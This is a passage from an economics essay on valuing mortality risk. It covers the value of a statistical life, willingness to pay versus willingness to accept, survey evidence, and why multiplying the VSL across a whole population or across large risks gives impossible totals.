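People who would refuse any sum of money to accept a risk don't necessarily value their lives infinitely. In the example, death lowers the person's utility by only 5 units, but no sum can compensate them for it because money is useless to them if they die. Linnerooth explains this by adapting an image of Broome's, in which somebody is compensated for a rainy day with a rare rose that needs sunshine to survive. The rose lasts a few hours in a drizzle but only seconds in a downpour, so it is worth least on the days when the person needs the most compensation.

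Philip Cook and Daniel Graham, whose model Linnerooth reviews, call the most a person would pay to escape a certain loss the "ransom" and the least they would take to suffer it the "compensation", which may be infinite. They apply the terms to anything the market can't replace, including a family dog or an ancestor's portrait. They argue that when fair insurance is available, the right value for protecting such a thing lies between the two. For the person in the example, the ransom for their life is $1.67 million and no compensation is enough, so the VSL of $10 million lies between them.

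### Howard's pill and the micromort

In a 1980 paper, "On making life and death decisions", Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, imagined someone being offered money to swallow a pill that would probably do nothing but might kill them. He asked how the price should change with the chance of death.

Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, keeps small risks readable by measuring them in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, and he puts the risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts per person a year. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts the risk of running a marathon at seven micromorts and that of a general anaesthetic at ten. A VSL of $10 million comes to $10 per micromort, the unit the EPA later proposed, so the risk of a marathon is valued at $70 and a year's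 risk from motor vehicles at about $2,700.

In the 1980 model, as Smith and Keeney describe it, the person uses any payment for taking the pill to buy a fairly priced annuity, which gives them the same extra amount to spend every year for life. Their utility depends on how much they spend each year and how long they live.

Howard returned to the problem in 1984. According to *Measures, Risk, Death, and War*, he found a wide "safety region" in which the price rises in proportion to the risk, so each micromort costs the same whether a person takes on one or a hundred. Beyond that region the price climbs faster, and in his example no amount of money would persuade the person to accept a risk above about 10%. Howard used a utility function with a ceiling, which makes such a limit unavoidable, and the numbers he chose determined where the limit fell.

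Smith and Keeney dropped the annuity and let Jack, their 30-year-old professor, save and borrow as he liked. They then priced a risk of death he would face at 40.

| Risk at age 40 | VSL rule | Jack would pay today to avoid it | Jack would demand today to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,435 | $6,381 | $6,494 |
| 1 in 100 | $64,350 | $59,498 | $71,001 |

For Jack, the rule is accurate to within about 1% for risks up to about 1,000 micromorts, or a 0.1% chance of death. Above that, the amount he would have to be paid to accept a risk increasingly exceeds the amount he would pay to avoid it. He would never pay more than about $1.1 million to avoid a risk, however large, and he would not accept a chance of death above 5.7% for any amount of money.

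Smith and Keeney's limit can be derived from their calculation that not being infinitely rich is as bad for Jack as losing 1.97 years of healthy life. No payment could give him more than that. If he died at 40, he would lose about 34 such years. A 5.7% chance of that is an average loss of about 1.97 years, so 5.7% is the largest risk that money could make up for. If Jack faced the risk today, he would stand to lose about 44 years, and the limit would be 4.5%.

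That is much lower than the 1 in 6 for the person with $2 million, although Jack's VSL is a similar multiple of his resources. The difference comes from how quickly extra money loses value to him. Spread over his whole life, Jack's resources come to about $40,000 a year. At that level, the utility curve Smith and Keeney give him has a θ of about 4, which gives a limit of about 6% in the formula above.

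They chose that curve by assuming Jack would be roughly indifferent to a coin toss that might raise his yearly spending by $10,000 or cut it by $5,000. They also tried stakes half and twice as large, and their results imply limits of about 0.3% and 19% for an immediate risk. The lower limit corresponds to a VSL of about $72 million, more than twice the highest estimate the EPA uses, so it is hard to take seriously. The upper limit corresponds to a VSL of about $3 million, which is low for an American but within the EPA's range. For somebody like Jack with no heirs, the limit is probably between a few per cent and 20%, a range that includes Howard's 10%.

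### Paying or accepting

In the model, a person would pay almost as much to avoid a small risk as they would want to be paid to bear it. The person with $2 million would pay $999.50 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 and would want $1,000.60 to bear it.

The gap is much bigger in surveys. Hammitt reports that across 41 experiments on health and safety, people asked for 5.1 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary private goods. The model produces a ratio of 5.1 only for risks between 11% and 12%, so the declining usefulness of money can't explain such a ratio at the tiny risks from which economists estimate the VSL. A general dislike of giving things up may be responsible, or people may refuse to name a low price for their own safety. The survey ratio also doesn't appear in the wages of people who change jobs. It is therefore weak support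 for the model's steep curve, even though in both cases people want more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it.

For large risks, a project's approval can depend on whether we ask what people would pay to avoid the risk or what they would have to be paid to accept it. Suppose a factory would earn its owner $1.2 million and expose the person in the example to a 15% risk of death. That person would pay at most $857,000 to stop the factory, which is less than the owner would earn, so the factory would be approved if we counted that sum as its cost. But they would demand $15 million to accept the risk, and counting that sum instead would make the cost more than twelve times the owner's earnings.

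The correct sum depends on who holds the right to begin with. If people have a right to be safe, the owner has to buy it from them, and the price is their willingness to accept. If the owner has a right to run the factory, the most he can get for giving it up is the willingness to pay of the people at risk. The two sums differ because holding the right makes a person wealthier. Once the person in the example has taken $2.5 million to bear a 10% risk, they would pay exactly $2.5 million to remove it.

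The case for giving the right to the people exposed starts with the usual test of whether a project's gainers could compensate its losers. People who face a new danger are losers, so the cost is the compensation they would accept. Linnerooth adds that reducing a person's chance of survival is morally different from declining to improve it. American law makes a similar distinction, in an example she takes from James Blumstein. The Supreme Court has required individual judgment before the state may execute anyone, but it has not read the constitution as guaranteeing public support to a haemophiliac who will die without it.

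Willingness to pay also gives poor people very little protection. The person with $2 million would pay at most $1.67 million to escape certain death, so a project that killed them and earned $1.7 million would pass. If the person had a tenth of that wealth, the project could earn far less and still pass. Owners also benefit from acting first. Before anybody builds the factory, the neighbours seem entitled to the safety they have, and a 10% risk to one of them costs $2.5 million. Once the factory is running, the analyst may treat the danger as part of the background and ask what the neighbours would pay to remove it, which lowers the cost of the same risk to $667,000.

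There is a reasonable case for measuring what people would pay to avoid a risk instead. Many risks are mutual, as on a road where every driver endangers the others, and somebody who buys a house beside an old airfield can't easily claim a right to have no planes overhead. Measuring compensation also gives people at high risk something close to a veto. Above the limit, one person's refusal outweighs any benefit to everybody else, even though that person stands to lose only a finite amount. Linnerooth shows that the payment to avoid a risk follows the actual loss of utility more closely, because people name it while they still have their usual chance of living to use the money. And the usual test doesn't require anybody to pay the compensation, so the person with the 10% risk may never receive the $2.5 million that would have made a dollar matter so little to them.

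The arguments from mutual risk work well for roads, where people share the danger and the benefit, and where the amount they would pay to avoid the risk is close to the amount they would accept to bear it. The arguments are much weaker when the risk is large and new and falls on people who gain little from it and have no say, which is how critics describe the risks that AI companies create. The people exposed then have a better claim than the project's owner, and the analyst should ask what they would accept. If they would accept no sum, the owner can't justify the project by pointing to compensation, even though an infinite cost is of little use in a cost-benefit calculation. He would need their consent on some other ground, or a public decision about how much risk one person may impose on another.

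## Evidence from surveys, estimated models and the Covid-19 pandemic

The theory predicts that payments rise almost in proportion to the risk removed while the risk is small, and level off once they take a large share of a person's wealth. Many surveys have tested the first prediction, and the answers usually contradict it. Nobody has tested the second directly, so the relevant figures come from models that economists fitted to household data or to the death rates they expected from Covid-19.

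### Surveys of small risks

People should be willing to pay almost twice as much for twice the reduction in risk, but most surveys don't find this. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues report that of the 405 VSL studies in a 2011 meta-analysis by Henrik Lindhjem and others, fewer than a fifth found that willingness to pay rose at all with the size of the risk reduction, let alone in proportion. Some of the others may not have been designed to test for this.

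James Hammitt and John Graham ran one of the founding tests in the late 1990s. Alan Krupnick and colleagues summarise it in the proceedings of an EPA workshop, *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children’s Health Issues* (1999). They report that people would pay only 23% more for an air bag that cut their risk by 10 in 10,000 than for one that cut it by 5 in 10,000. When the question described larger risks, people would pay 6% more for a cut of 15 in 10,000 than for a cut of 10 in 10,000, although the cut was 50% bigger. Krupnick and colleagues also mention a bus-trip question in Jones-Lee's British survey, in which people offered about the same for a cut of 1 in 100,000 as for one of 7 in 100,000. The difference was not statistically significant.

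The theoretical curve cannot produce answers this flat. Payments would level off early for someone with a VSL of $10 million who can draw on only $60,000 of annual income. Yet with θ at 2, the formula pv/(1 + pv) implies that this person would pay 86% more for a risk reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000, and 40% more for 15 in 10,000 than for 10. If they could draw on $2 million of lifetime resources, their payments would be almost exactly proportional to the risk reduction.

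Misunderstanding is the more likely cause. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. The best evidence comes from *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001), an experiment that tried to make the numbers easier to grasp by using pictures. The researchers recruited Americans by dialling random telephone numbers and asked about a side-impact air bag that would lower the yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some respondents were told that their present risk was 2.0 in 10,000 and others 2.5, so the air bag offered the second group twice the reduction in risk. The researchers also randomly assigned people to receive one of three pictures of the risk by post, or none. The EPA proceedings contain the preliminary results from 1,104 interviews.

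| Picture of the risk | Respondents | Payment for the larger cut ÷ payment for the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | 288 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | 264 | 1.65 |
| Sheet of 25,000 dots | 275 | 1.92 |

The theory predicts that people will pay between about 1.98 and 2 times as much for the larger cut in risk as for the smaller one. In their final paper, Corso and colleagues concluded that payments were consistent with proportionality among people who saw the dots or the logarithmic scale, but not among those who saw the linear scale. People who saw no picture did not offer significantly more for the larger cut.

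The sheet of dots didn't change respondents' wealth. Random assignment makes the groups similar in income and in attitudes to risk, so if the declining usefulness of money had flattened the payments, it should have done so in every group. Respondents also couldn't have simply doubled an earlier answer, because each of them priced only one size of risk reduction.

The size of the payments is also evidence against curvature. For respondents shown no picture, the median payment works out at about $233 for the smaller cut and $256 for the larger, a ratio of 1.10. With θ at 2, the formula gives a ratio that low only when the smaller payment takes 82% of a person's wealth, which would mean these respondents owned about $285 each.

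The experiment is less conclusive about how well the dots work. The group that saw them had 275 people, and the 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 1.3 to 2.9. The difference between this group and the people who saw no picture just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other aids have failed, including one in which Hammitt and Graham told some respondents that a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 was like 105 minutes in a year. The amounts those respondents would pay were no more sensitive to the size of the risk than other respondents' amounts.

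Critics of such surveys, including Daniel Kahneman and Jerry Hausman, have a harsher explanation, that people have no settled price for these things and make one up when asked. The improvement with the dots is some evidence against that, at least for car safety. But a survey that doesn't help people with the numbers probably measures general approval of safety more than a price for a particular amount of it.

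Researchers now often use near-proportionality to check the quality of a survey. *Valuing Mortality Risk in China*, by Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, applied this check to surveys of Chengdu residents from 2005 and 2016, and tested how the results changed when respondents who failed it were left out. *Peeling back the onion* (Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo, 2017) applied similar tests to a representative sample of French adults. This is a sensible way to find respondents who understood the question, but the remaining answers can't count as evidence for the theory, because the researchers kept them for agreeing with it.

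### Asking about larger risks

One way around the problem is to ask about larger risks, which people find easier to grasp. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite a study in which people understood cancer risks of around 1 in 100 better than risks of around 1 in 1,000, and remembered them better three weeks later. But dividing the amount people would pay by such a large reduction in risk gives a VSL that is too low.

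Their correction recovers the VSL from three measurements of how a person's payment changes:

VSL = (a + b) ÷ (1 − c)

Here a is the rate at which the payment rises with the size of the cut in risk, b is the rate at which it rises with baseline risk for a fixed cut, and c is the amount it rises for each extra dollar of wealth.

For example, the person with $2 million and θ at 2 would pay $667,000 to remove a 10% risk. Dividing that payment by 10% gives only $6.67 million. At this level of risk, a is $4 million per death prevented, b is $444,000, and c is 60 cents. Adding a and b and dividing by 1 − c, or 0.4, gives $11.1 million, which is the person's true VSL when they face a 10% risk. Most of the correction comes from c. A payment that would rise by 60 cents with an extra dollar of wealth depends heavily on what the person can afford.

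No survey has yet collected all three measurements for large risks. The 30% to 37% shortfall that Herrera-Araujo and colleagues found without the correction comes from simulated respondents. They generated 1,000 data sets of 5,000 people each, loosely based on a real survey about cancer among Europeans aged 45 to 60. The average simulated respondent had a 2.5% chance of developing cancer within five years, and the larger programmes lowered that chance by about 0.9 percentage points. The real survey could not supply b because it gave every respondent the same baseline risk.

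The researchers programmed the imaginary people to obey the theory, so the exercise shows that the correction works when answers are noisy, but not that real payments follow the curve. The imaginary people had an average VSL of only about $680,000, less than a tenth of the official American figures, on incomes averaging roughly $60,000. Payments level off sooner when the VSL is high compared with income, so the uncorrected error in a real American survey would probably be larger, if Americans behave as the theory predicts.

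Real respondents may also misjudge the probabilities, since people often give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. The correction does not remove this distortion. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues hope to run the survey on real people, and they leave open whether anybody would pay the large shares of income that the theory implies.

### The gunpoint value

The payment curve ends at the most a person would pay to escape immediate and certain death. This is Cook and Graham's "ransom" applied to the person's own life. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2022), in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, call it the gunpoint value and estimate it at $251,000 for the average American in their data. For the same people, they estimate a VSL of $4.98 million, about twenty times as much.

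In one study, researchers modelled a person who faces some risk of illness and death and decides how much to spend, how to invest, and how much health care and insurance to buy. They fitted the model to the decisions of households in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, and used it to calculate what those people would pay to avoid dying, instead of asking them directly.

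The same model gives a human-capital value of $300,000. This is what a person's future income is worth today, minus what they must spend to stay healthy enough to earn it. It is close to the gunpoint value because somebody facing certain death can pay only their savings and future income, less the minimum they need to live on. Their attitude to risk doesn't matter because the threat is certain.

The human-capital value resembles the lost-earnings measure that governments used before the VSL, but this similarity is not a reason to return to that measure. Earnings limit how much people can pay, but people can lose far more than that amount by dying.

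Hugonnier and colleagues attribute the difference between the VSL and the gunpoint value to the strong curvature of willingness to pay as the risk changes. This agrees with the argument against multiplying up the VSL, but the factor of twenty needs some care.

In their model, the VSL divided by the gunpoint value depends only on how much of each extra dollar of wealth people spend in a year. If they spend five cents, the ratio is 20. An earlier version, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018), put the VSL at $8.35 million and the gunpoint value at $447,000. Both estimates fell by 40% or more before publication, but the ratio only rose from 18.7 to 19.8. The ratio is more stable than the dollar figures, but much of that stability comes from how the model ties it to spending.

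The online appendix points to another difficulty, which is that Hugonnier and colleagues study permanent changes in a person's yearly risk of death, whereas American agencies price the risk of a single year. A permanent change adds up over decades, so each unit of yearly risk is more expensive. Some of the twentyfold gap therefore probably comes from the extra years of exposure, and a model that priced one year's risk might give a smaller ratio.

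They also leave out any wish to provide for a family. Parents who gave a robber everything would have nothing left for their children, but if they refused and died, the children would inherit. The gunpoint value for these parents could be well below $251,000.

St-Amour (2022), in *Valuing Life over the Life Cycle*, calibrated a later model to household behaviour at different ages and found a similar VSL, close to $6 million. In that model, people would want more money to give up a permanent gain in longevity than they would pay to obtain it, although the two sums are about equal for one-off changes. The difference is in the same direction as with payments for accepting large risks, but it too is calculated from a model.

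### A year's consumption against Covid-19

In June 2020, Hall and colleagues used the theory to calculate what share of one year's consumption Americans should be willing to give up to avoid all the deaths Covid-19 would otherwise cause. In their calculation, a planner gives everyone's welfare equal weight, and each person gives up the same share of their spending.

From the EPA's VSL, Hall and colleagues calculated that a year of life was worth about six years of an average person's consumption. Victims of the virus would lose 14.5 years on average, because most of them were old. The loss from each death was therefore worth 87 years of consumption, so v is 87 when wealth is taken to be one year's consumption. For p, they used two death rates. The higher, 0.81%, came from Imperial College London's projection for a country that took no action and where three quarters of people caught the virus.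 The lower, 0.44%, drew on antibody tests in Indiana. The table shows the share of one year's consumption they calculated for each rate, and how the results change if a year of life is worth five or seven years of consumption instead of six.

| Death rate | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | VSL rule | Curved utility, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81% | 5 | 58.7% | 37.0% |
| 0.81% | 6 | 70.5% | 41.3% |
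| 0.81% | 7 | 82.2% | 45.1% |
| 0.44% | 5 | 32.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.44% | 6 | 38.4% | 27.7% |
| 0.44% | 7 | 44.8% | 30.9% |

The formula pv/(1 + pv) reproduces every figure in the last column, but that doesn't test the theory, because Hall and colleagues use the same utility function.

Using the curve also makes the estimate less sensitive to the VSL. At the higher death rate, raising the value of a year of life from five years of consumption to seven increases the VSL rule's estimate by 40%, but the estimate from the curve by only 22%. When payments are large, disagreement about the right VSL matters less than it does for an ordinary safety rule, and people's limited resources matter more.

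Other economists valued the pandemic's deaths without the curve and got higher totals. American consumption was $14.7 trillion a year, so Hall and colleagues' 41.3% comes to $6.1 trillion. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam arrived at $7.9 trillion, even though they assumed 1.7 million deaths rather than 2.7 million. Luigi Zingales assumed 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each victim, and arrived at $65 trillion, more than four years of American consumption. With the same inputs, the θ = 2 formula gives 82% of one year's consumption, or about $12 trillion. Most of Zingales's excess over Hall and colleagues comes from his assumptions about deaths and lost years, but those assumptions give a total several times a year's consumption only under the VSL rule.

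The VSL rule's main figure also stayed below 100% because the virus mostly killed older people. If it had killed people of all ages equally, with each victim losing about 40 years of life, the rule would have given a figure of 194% of a year's consumption, compared with 66% under the curved formula.

Hall and colleagues count only deaths. They think illness among survivors could conceivably be as great a loss as the deaths, so people might reasonably have given up more than 41% to avoid the whole pandemic.

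How much Americans gave up in 2020 would be a poor test of these numbers. Spending fell partly because shops closed and people lost their jobs, and nobody could pay a stated share of their income to make the virus disappear.

### Risks that nobody has had to price

The Covid-19 calculations cover the largest shared risks in this work, but even the 7.2 million deaths that Zingales assumed would be only about 2% of Americans. The air-bag surveys cover risks only up to 15 in 10,000. Hugonnier and colleagues consider certain death, but only for one person at a time. The victim pays a ransom to someone who will survive to spend it, and can expect to earn wages in a normal economy afterwards.

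No study observes what people choose when a single danger will probably kill everybody. There is no market data, because nobody has ever sold protection against such a danger. Researchers could ask about it in a survey, and respondents would probably find a 10% or 50% risk easier to understand than a 1 in 10,000 risk. But they would have to imagine giving up most of what they own, which few people have practice doing.

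Even careful answers would be hard to interpret. Krupnick and colleagues warn in the EPA proceedings that when people value a programme that protects the public, they usually include what they would pay to protect others. Somebody asked about a danger to everyone would be thinking of their children as well as themselves, and a researcher would have no obvious way to isolate what that person would pay to reduce their own risk.

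## Adding the payments up over a whole population

Eight billion people at a VSL of $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $118 trillion in 2025 and forecasts $126 trillion for 2026. At the 2026 rate, the world would take about 630 years to produce $80,000 trillion worth of goods and services.

People own more than they produce in a year, but still far too little to cover the payments. The *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), from the Swiss bank UBS, covers 56 markets whose households owned about $518 trillion, net of debt, at the end of 2025. The bank estimates that these markets hold over 92% of the world's wealth, so the world total is at most about $563 trillion. The $80 quadrillion is 142 times that.

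Household wealth leaves out future pay, which is most of what a typical worker has to draw on. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) accounts for future pay by taking lifetime consumption to be about 40 times a year's consumption. Forty years of world output at the 2026 rate is $5.05 quadrillion, which includes income from property as well as work. The $80 quadrillion is still 16 times as large.

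Counting only the United States avoids the objection that most people are much poorer than Americans and have a lower VSL. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans add up to $3.4 quadrillion. American output in 2026 is about $31.8 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a chart drawn from IMF data, so forty years of output is $1.27 quadrillion. Martin and Pindyck did the same sum with older figures and got about $3 quadrillion for the lives and $0.8 quadrillion for forty years of output.

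The other way to avoid the complaint is to scale each country's VSL to its income, commonly at 100 to 160 times income per head. Since income per head times population is total income, the world total is then 100 to 160 times world output, however many people share it.

| | Total at the VSL | Years of output | Multiple of household wealth | Multiple of 40 years' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | 633 | 142 | 16 |
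| United States, $10 million each | $3.4 quadrillion | 107 | 18 | 2.7 |
| World, 100 times income per head | $12.6 quadrillion | 100 | 22 | 2.5 |
| World, 160 times income per head | $20.2 quadrillion | 160 | 36 | 4 |

The smallest excess, 2.5 times, depends on counting only forty years of output. Counting all future output, discounted at a rate only one percentage point above its growth rate, would give a value of 100 times this year's output, which equals the lower of the two scaled totals. But most of that output would come from people who haven't been born. People alive today can leave them debts but can't use their labour now.

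### The number of people and the size of the risk

The number of people does not explain these absurd totals. Suppose a programme cuts everybody's risk of death by one in a million. At the American VSL, each person would pay $10, and eight billion people would pay $80 billion, or about 0.06% of world output. The programme would prevent 8,000 deaths on average. Many of the world's poor would not pay $10 for so little extra safety, but with the scaled VSL the total is still $13 billion to $20 billion. The world could easily pay either amount, and multiplying the VSL by the 8,000 expected deaths gives a sensible answer.

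Suppose all 1,000 people in a village will die unless they pay for a rescue, and each has lifetime resources of $2 million. The same multiplication gives $10 billion, but the villagers have only $2 billion between them. The method fails here, even though it works for eight billion people, because each villager's risk is a million times larger.

The payment formula from earlier, pv/(1 + pv), gives the same result. If N identical people each have wealth w, together they would pay

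total payment = Nw × pv/(1 + pv)

Their total wealth is Nw, and the fraction multiplying it is always less than 1, so the total payment cannot exceed their total wealth. The VSL rule's error is a factor of 1 + pv, which doesn't depend on N, so adding people doesn't change the percentage error.

The table applies this to the whole world, giving each person an equal share of forty years' output, or about $631,000. The VSL is 160 times income per head, or about $2.5 million, so v is 4. As before, θ is 2. The figures illustrate the model.

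| Cut in everybody's risk | VSL rule | Total payment | Share of resources paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $20.2 billion | $20.2 billion | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20.2 trillion | $20.1 trillion | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | $202 trillion | $194 trillion | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10 | $2.0 quadrillion | $1.4 quadrillion | 29% |
| Certain death to none | $20.2 quadrillion | $4.0 quadrillion | 80% |

Unequal wealth doesn't make the multiplication valid. Each person's payment is less than that person's wealth, so the sum of the payments is less than the sum of the wealth. But inequality does mean that most of any very large total payment would have to come from a small group, and its size would mainly reflect how much that group wanted to live. In UBS's figures, 58 million adults with more than $1 million each own 48% of all household wealth, while the 1.62 billion adults with less than $10,000 own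 about $2,000 each on average.

The payment in the 1-in-100 row is close to the VSL rule and takes under 4% of resources, but it comes to $194 trillion, about a year and a half of world output. People and countries can borrow from one another, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. It can cut back on investment and let roads and factories wear out, but it can't use next year's labour this year. If the whole payment had to come out of one year's output, v would be 160 rather than 4, and the same 1% risk would be worth 62% of that output, or $78 trillion. Spreading the work over decades helps only if the danger develops slowly enough.

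### Cutting a large risk into small slices

Defenders of the multiplication reply that a 50% risk of death is the same as 500,000 risks of one in a million. They argue that the VSL correctly prices each small risk at $10, so the total must be $5 million, even for somebody who owns $2 million.

The $10 price holds only for a person who has not yet bought the other slices. Suppose the person from the earlier example, with $2 million and θ at 2, faces a 50% risk, and somebody offers to remove it ten percentage points at a time, charging the most they would pay for each slice. They pay for each slice out of the money left after buying the earlier ones.

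| Risk falls | Money before paying | VSL rule | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | $2,000,000 | $1 million | $909,000 |
| 40% to 30% | $1,091,000 | $1 million | $267,000 |
| 30% to 20% | $824,000 | $1 million | $128,000 |
| 20% to 10% | $696,000 | $1 million | $75,000 |
| 10% to zero | $621,000 | $1 million | $49,000 |

The five payments add up to $1.43 million, exactly what this person would pay to remove the whole risk at once. The VSL rule gives $5 million, and by the third slice its price is more than the person has left.

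Cutting the risk into thinner slices doesn't change the total payment. If the seller cuts it into 500,000 slices of one in a million, the person pays $20 for the first, because of the dead-anyway effect, and 41 cents for the last. The VSL gives the correct price for every slice if it is recalculated after each purchase, but the slicing argument prices them all using the VSL from before the first purchase.

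Hoehn and Randall (1985), in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, prove the general version. An analyst can correctly value a policy with many parts either all at once or one part at a time, assuming at each step that the earlier parts are already in place and paid for. Both methods give the same total. But the value of each part depends on its place in the sequence, so a part has no single value of its own. In the example, a ten-point cut is worth $909,000 if it comes first and $49,000 if it comes last.

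Slicing does work for some risks that people face repeatedly. Viscusi's average worker gets $360 a year for the danger of the job, or $14,400 over forty years. Pricing each year separately works here because forty risks of 1 in 25,000 add up to only 0.16%. The total risk has to be small, as well as the risk in each slice.

### Projects that compete for the same money

Governments in effect offer safety in separate pieces when different agencies propose separate rules. A 1981 order told American agencies to take major regulatory action only if the potential benefits outweighed the costs. In their 1989 article "Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test", Hoehn and Randall point out that agencies usually apply such a test to each proposal as though it were the only one.

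Hammitt's household has $60,000 a year and faces a 1% risk of death. Suppose fifty agencies each propose a rule that would cut this risk by 1 in 5,000 and cost the household $1,500 a year. With ε at 1, Hammitt's formula implies that the household would pay $1,967 for any one of these rules, so each rule passes when judged alone. But all fifty together would cost $75,000, which is more than the household's income, and removing the whole 1% risk is worth only $48,600 to it. If the agencies took turns and each allowed for what the household had already paid, the first ten rules would pass and the other forty would fail.

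Hoehn and Randall prove that the sum of separately measured values must eventually exceed what people would pay for the whole list of projects. They assume that agencies can always find another project with net benefits, valued separately, above some fixed amount. The sum then grows without limit, but people can't pay more than their resources. If each project seems to be worth at least $100 to a household with $60,000, the sum exceeds what the household would pay by the 601st project at the latest. It can happen much sooner, and the theorem doesn't give the earliest point.

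Mistakes in valuing projects separately can't be relied on to cancel out over a long list. Some projects make others more valuable, as a footpath does for a clean river, but Hoehn and Randall show that this happens only if the projects are linked in how people use them and the link is strong enough to outweigh the competition for money. Unconnected projects always compete. In Hoehn and Randall's own study of air quality, adding up separate valuations overstated the total benefit by about 35% and some of the parts by more than 400%.

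The bias is worse when a policy also imposes losses. If the losses compete in the same way as the benefits, valuing them separately understates the compensation people would demand, for the same reason that valuing the benefits separately overstates what people would pay. An analyst who then subtracts the losses from the benefits makes two errors that both favour the policy.

### Choosing which catastrophes to prevent

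A few very large projects can compete for people's resources as much as thousands of small ones. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two disasters, each of which will halve the world's future consumption unless people prevent it. If both strike, a quarter of consumption is left. With θ at 2, people would give up 40% of consumption, now and in the future, to prevent either disaster while the other remained a threat. To prevent both, they would give up 60%, rather than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate payments.

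Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Either project is worth doing on its own, since people would give up 40% to prevent one disaster. Once they have prevented one, however, they would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the other. The best policy is therefore to prevent only one, though preventing both is still better than preventing neither.

The remaining disaster raises the value of preventing the first because it would leave people poor, and a loss hurts poor people more. If only one of the disasters existed, people would give up 33% to prevent it, and the project would fail. An analyst who studies one disaster at a time can therefore undervalue prevention by leaving out the other disasters, or overestimate how affordable it is by leaving out the other projects.

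The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) summarises a larger example from the same paper, with seven possible catastrophes. Society would be willing to pay to avert any one of them alone, but does best by averting five. The most damaging, a climate catastrophe that permanently cuts output by 20%, is one of the two left out because it is relatively unlikely. The probabilities and costs are rough guesses, so the example doesn't justify ignoring climate change. It does rule out simply starting with the worst danger and working down the list until the money runs out. In a case Martin and Pindyck construct with three catastrophes, averting the first has by far the largest surplus of benefit over cost, but the best policy is to avert only the other two.

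### Turning deaths into lost consumption

The 2015 model covers disasters that make people poorer. To compare these with disasters that kill, Martin and Pindyck (2020) convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They take the VSL to be seven times lifetime consumption (v = 7), about the average in the studies they review.

With θ at 2, a death is then as bad as a fall in that person's consumption to one eighth. If a disaster kills a random fraction p of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, it is as bad as losing this share of everybody's consumption:

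equivalent loss of consumption = 7p/(1 + 7p)

The equivalent fall in consumption is again pv/(1 + pv). A pandemic that killed 5% of people, roughly as the Spanish flu of 1918 did, would be as bad as a 26% fall in everybody's consumption, and one that killed 10% would be as bad as a 41% fall. Under the VSL rule, the equivalent falls would be 35% and 70%.

The conversion gives strange results for very large death tolls, particularly when θ is high. When θ is 4, a 64% fall in consumption counts as no better than death, and a disaster that kills 80% of the population counts as exactly as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 62%. Few people would think those two disasters equally bad. As with the payment to escape certain death, the strange result comes from the assumption about θ.

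Most of the paper deals with smaller losses. Pandemics and economic slumps strike at random, repeatedly and independently of each other, and Martin and Pindyck ask what share of consumption people would permanently give up to end them. The table shows their two sets of assumptions, with θ at 3. The row for ending both comes from putting these assumptions into their formula.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
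|---|---|---|
| Average time between pandemics | 50 years | 25 years |
| Average share of people killed in a pandemic | 4% | 4% |
| Average time between slumps | 13 years | 3.4 years |
| Average fall in consumption in a slump | 12% | 5% |
| Payment to end pandemics | 10% | 18% |
| Payment to end slumps | 23% | 31% |
| Payment to end both | 29% | 38% |

Adding the separate payments would give 33% and 49%, so the error grows with the size of the threats. Martin and Pindyck also find that 35% to 40% of the payment to end pandemics exists only because people face slumps too. The threat of pandemics likewise accounts for 13% to 17% of the payment to end slumps.

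The effect of slumps on the pandemic figure is less certain than the rest because it depends on Martin and Pindyck's assumption that the VSL stays at seven times lifetime consumption however poor people become. For the person with $2 million and θ at 2, the VSL falls faster than wealth does, so slumps would lower the share of consumption that people with those preferences would give up to end pandemics, rather than raise it. For two disasters that only destroy consumption, as in the 2015 example, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on how the VSL changes with wealth, as long as θ is above 1.

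Even with a much lower VSL, only two or three times lifetime consumption, the pandemic payments would still be 4% to 9% of Americans' consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was about $8 billion that year. Willingness to pay is only an upper limit on what people should spend, and Martin and Pindyck cite several studies that estimate the cost of greatly reducing pandemic risk to be well below it. Their case for spending more doesn't depend on multiplying the VSL by the population, which gives impossible totals.

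### Why a dollar stops being a fixed measure

All these sums in dollars depend on prices staying the same while people spend the money. One new rule about car roofs will hardly affect prices, but diverting a third of world output would change nearly all of them.

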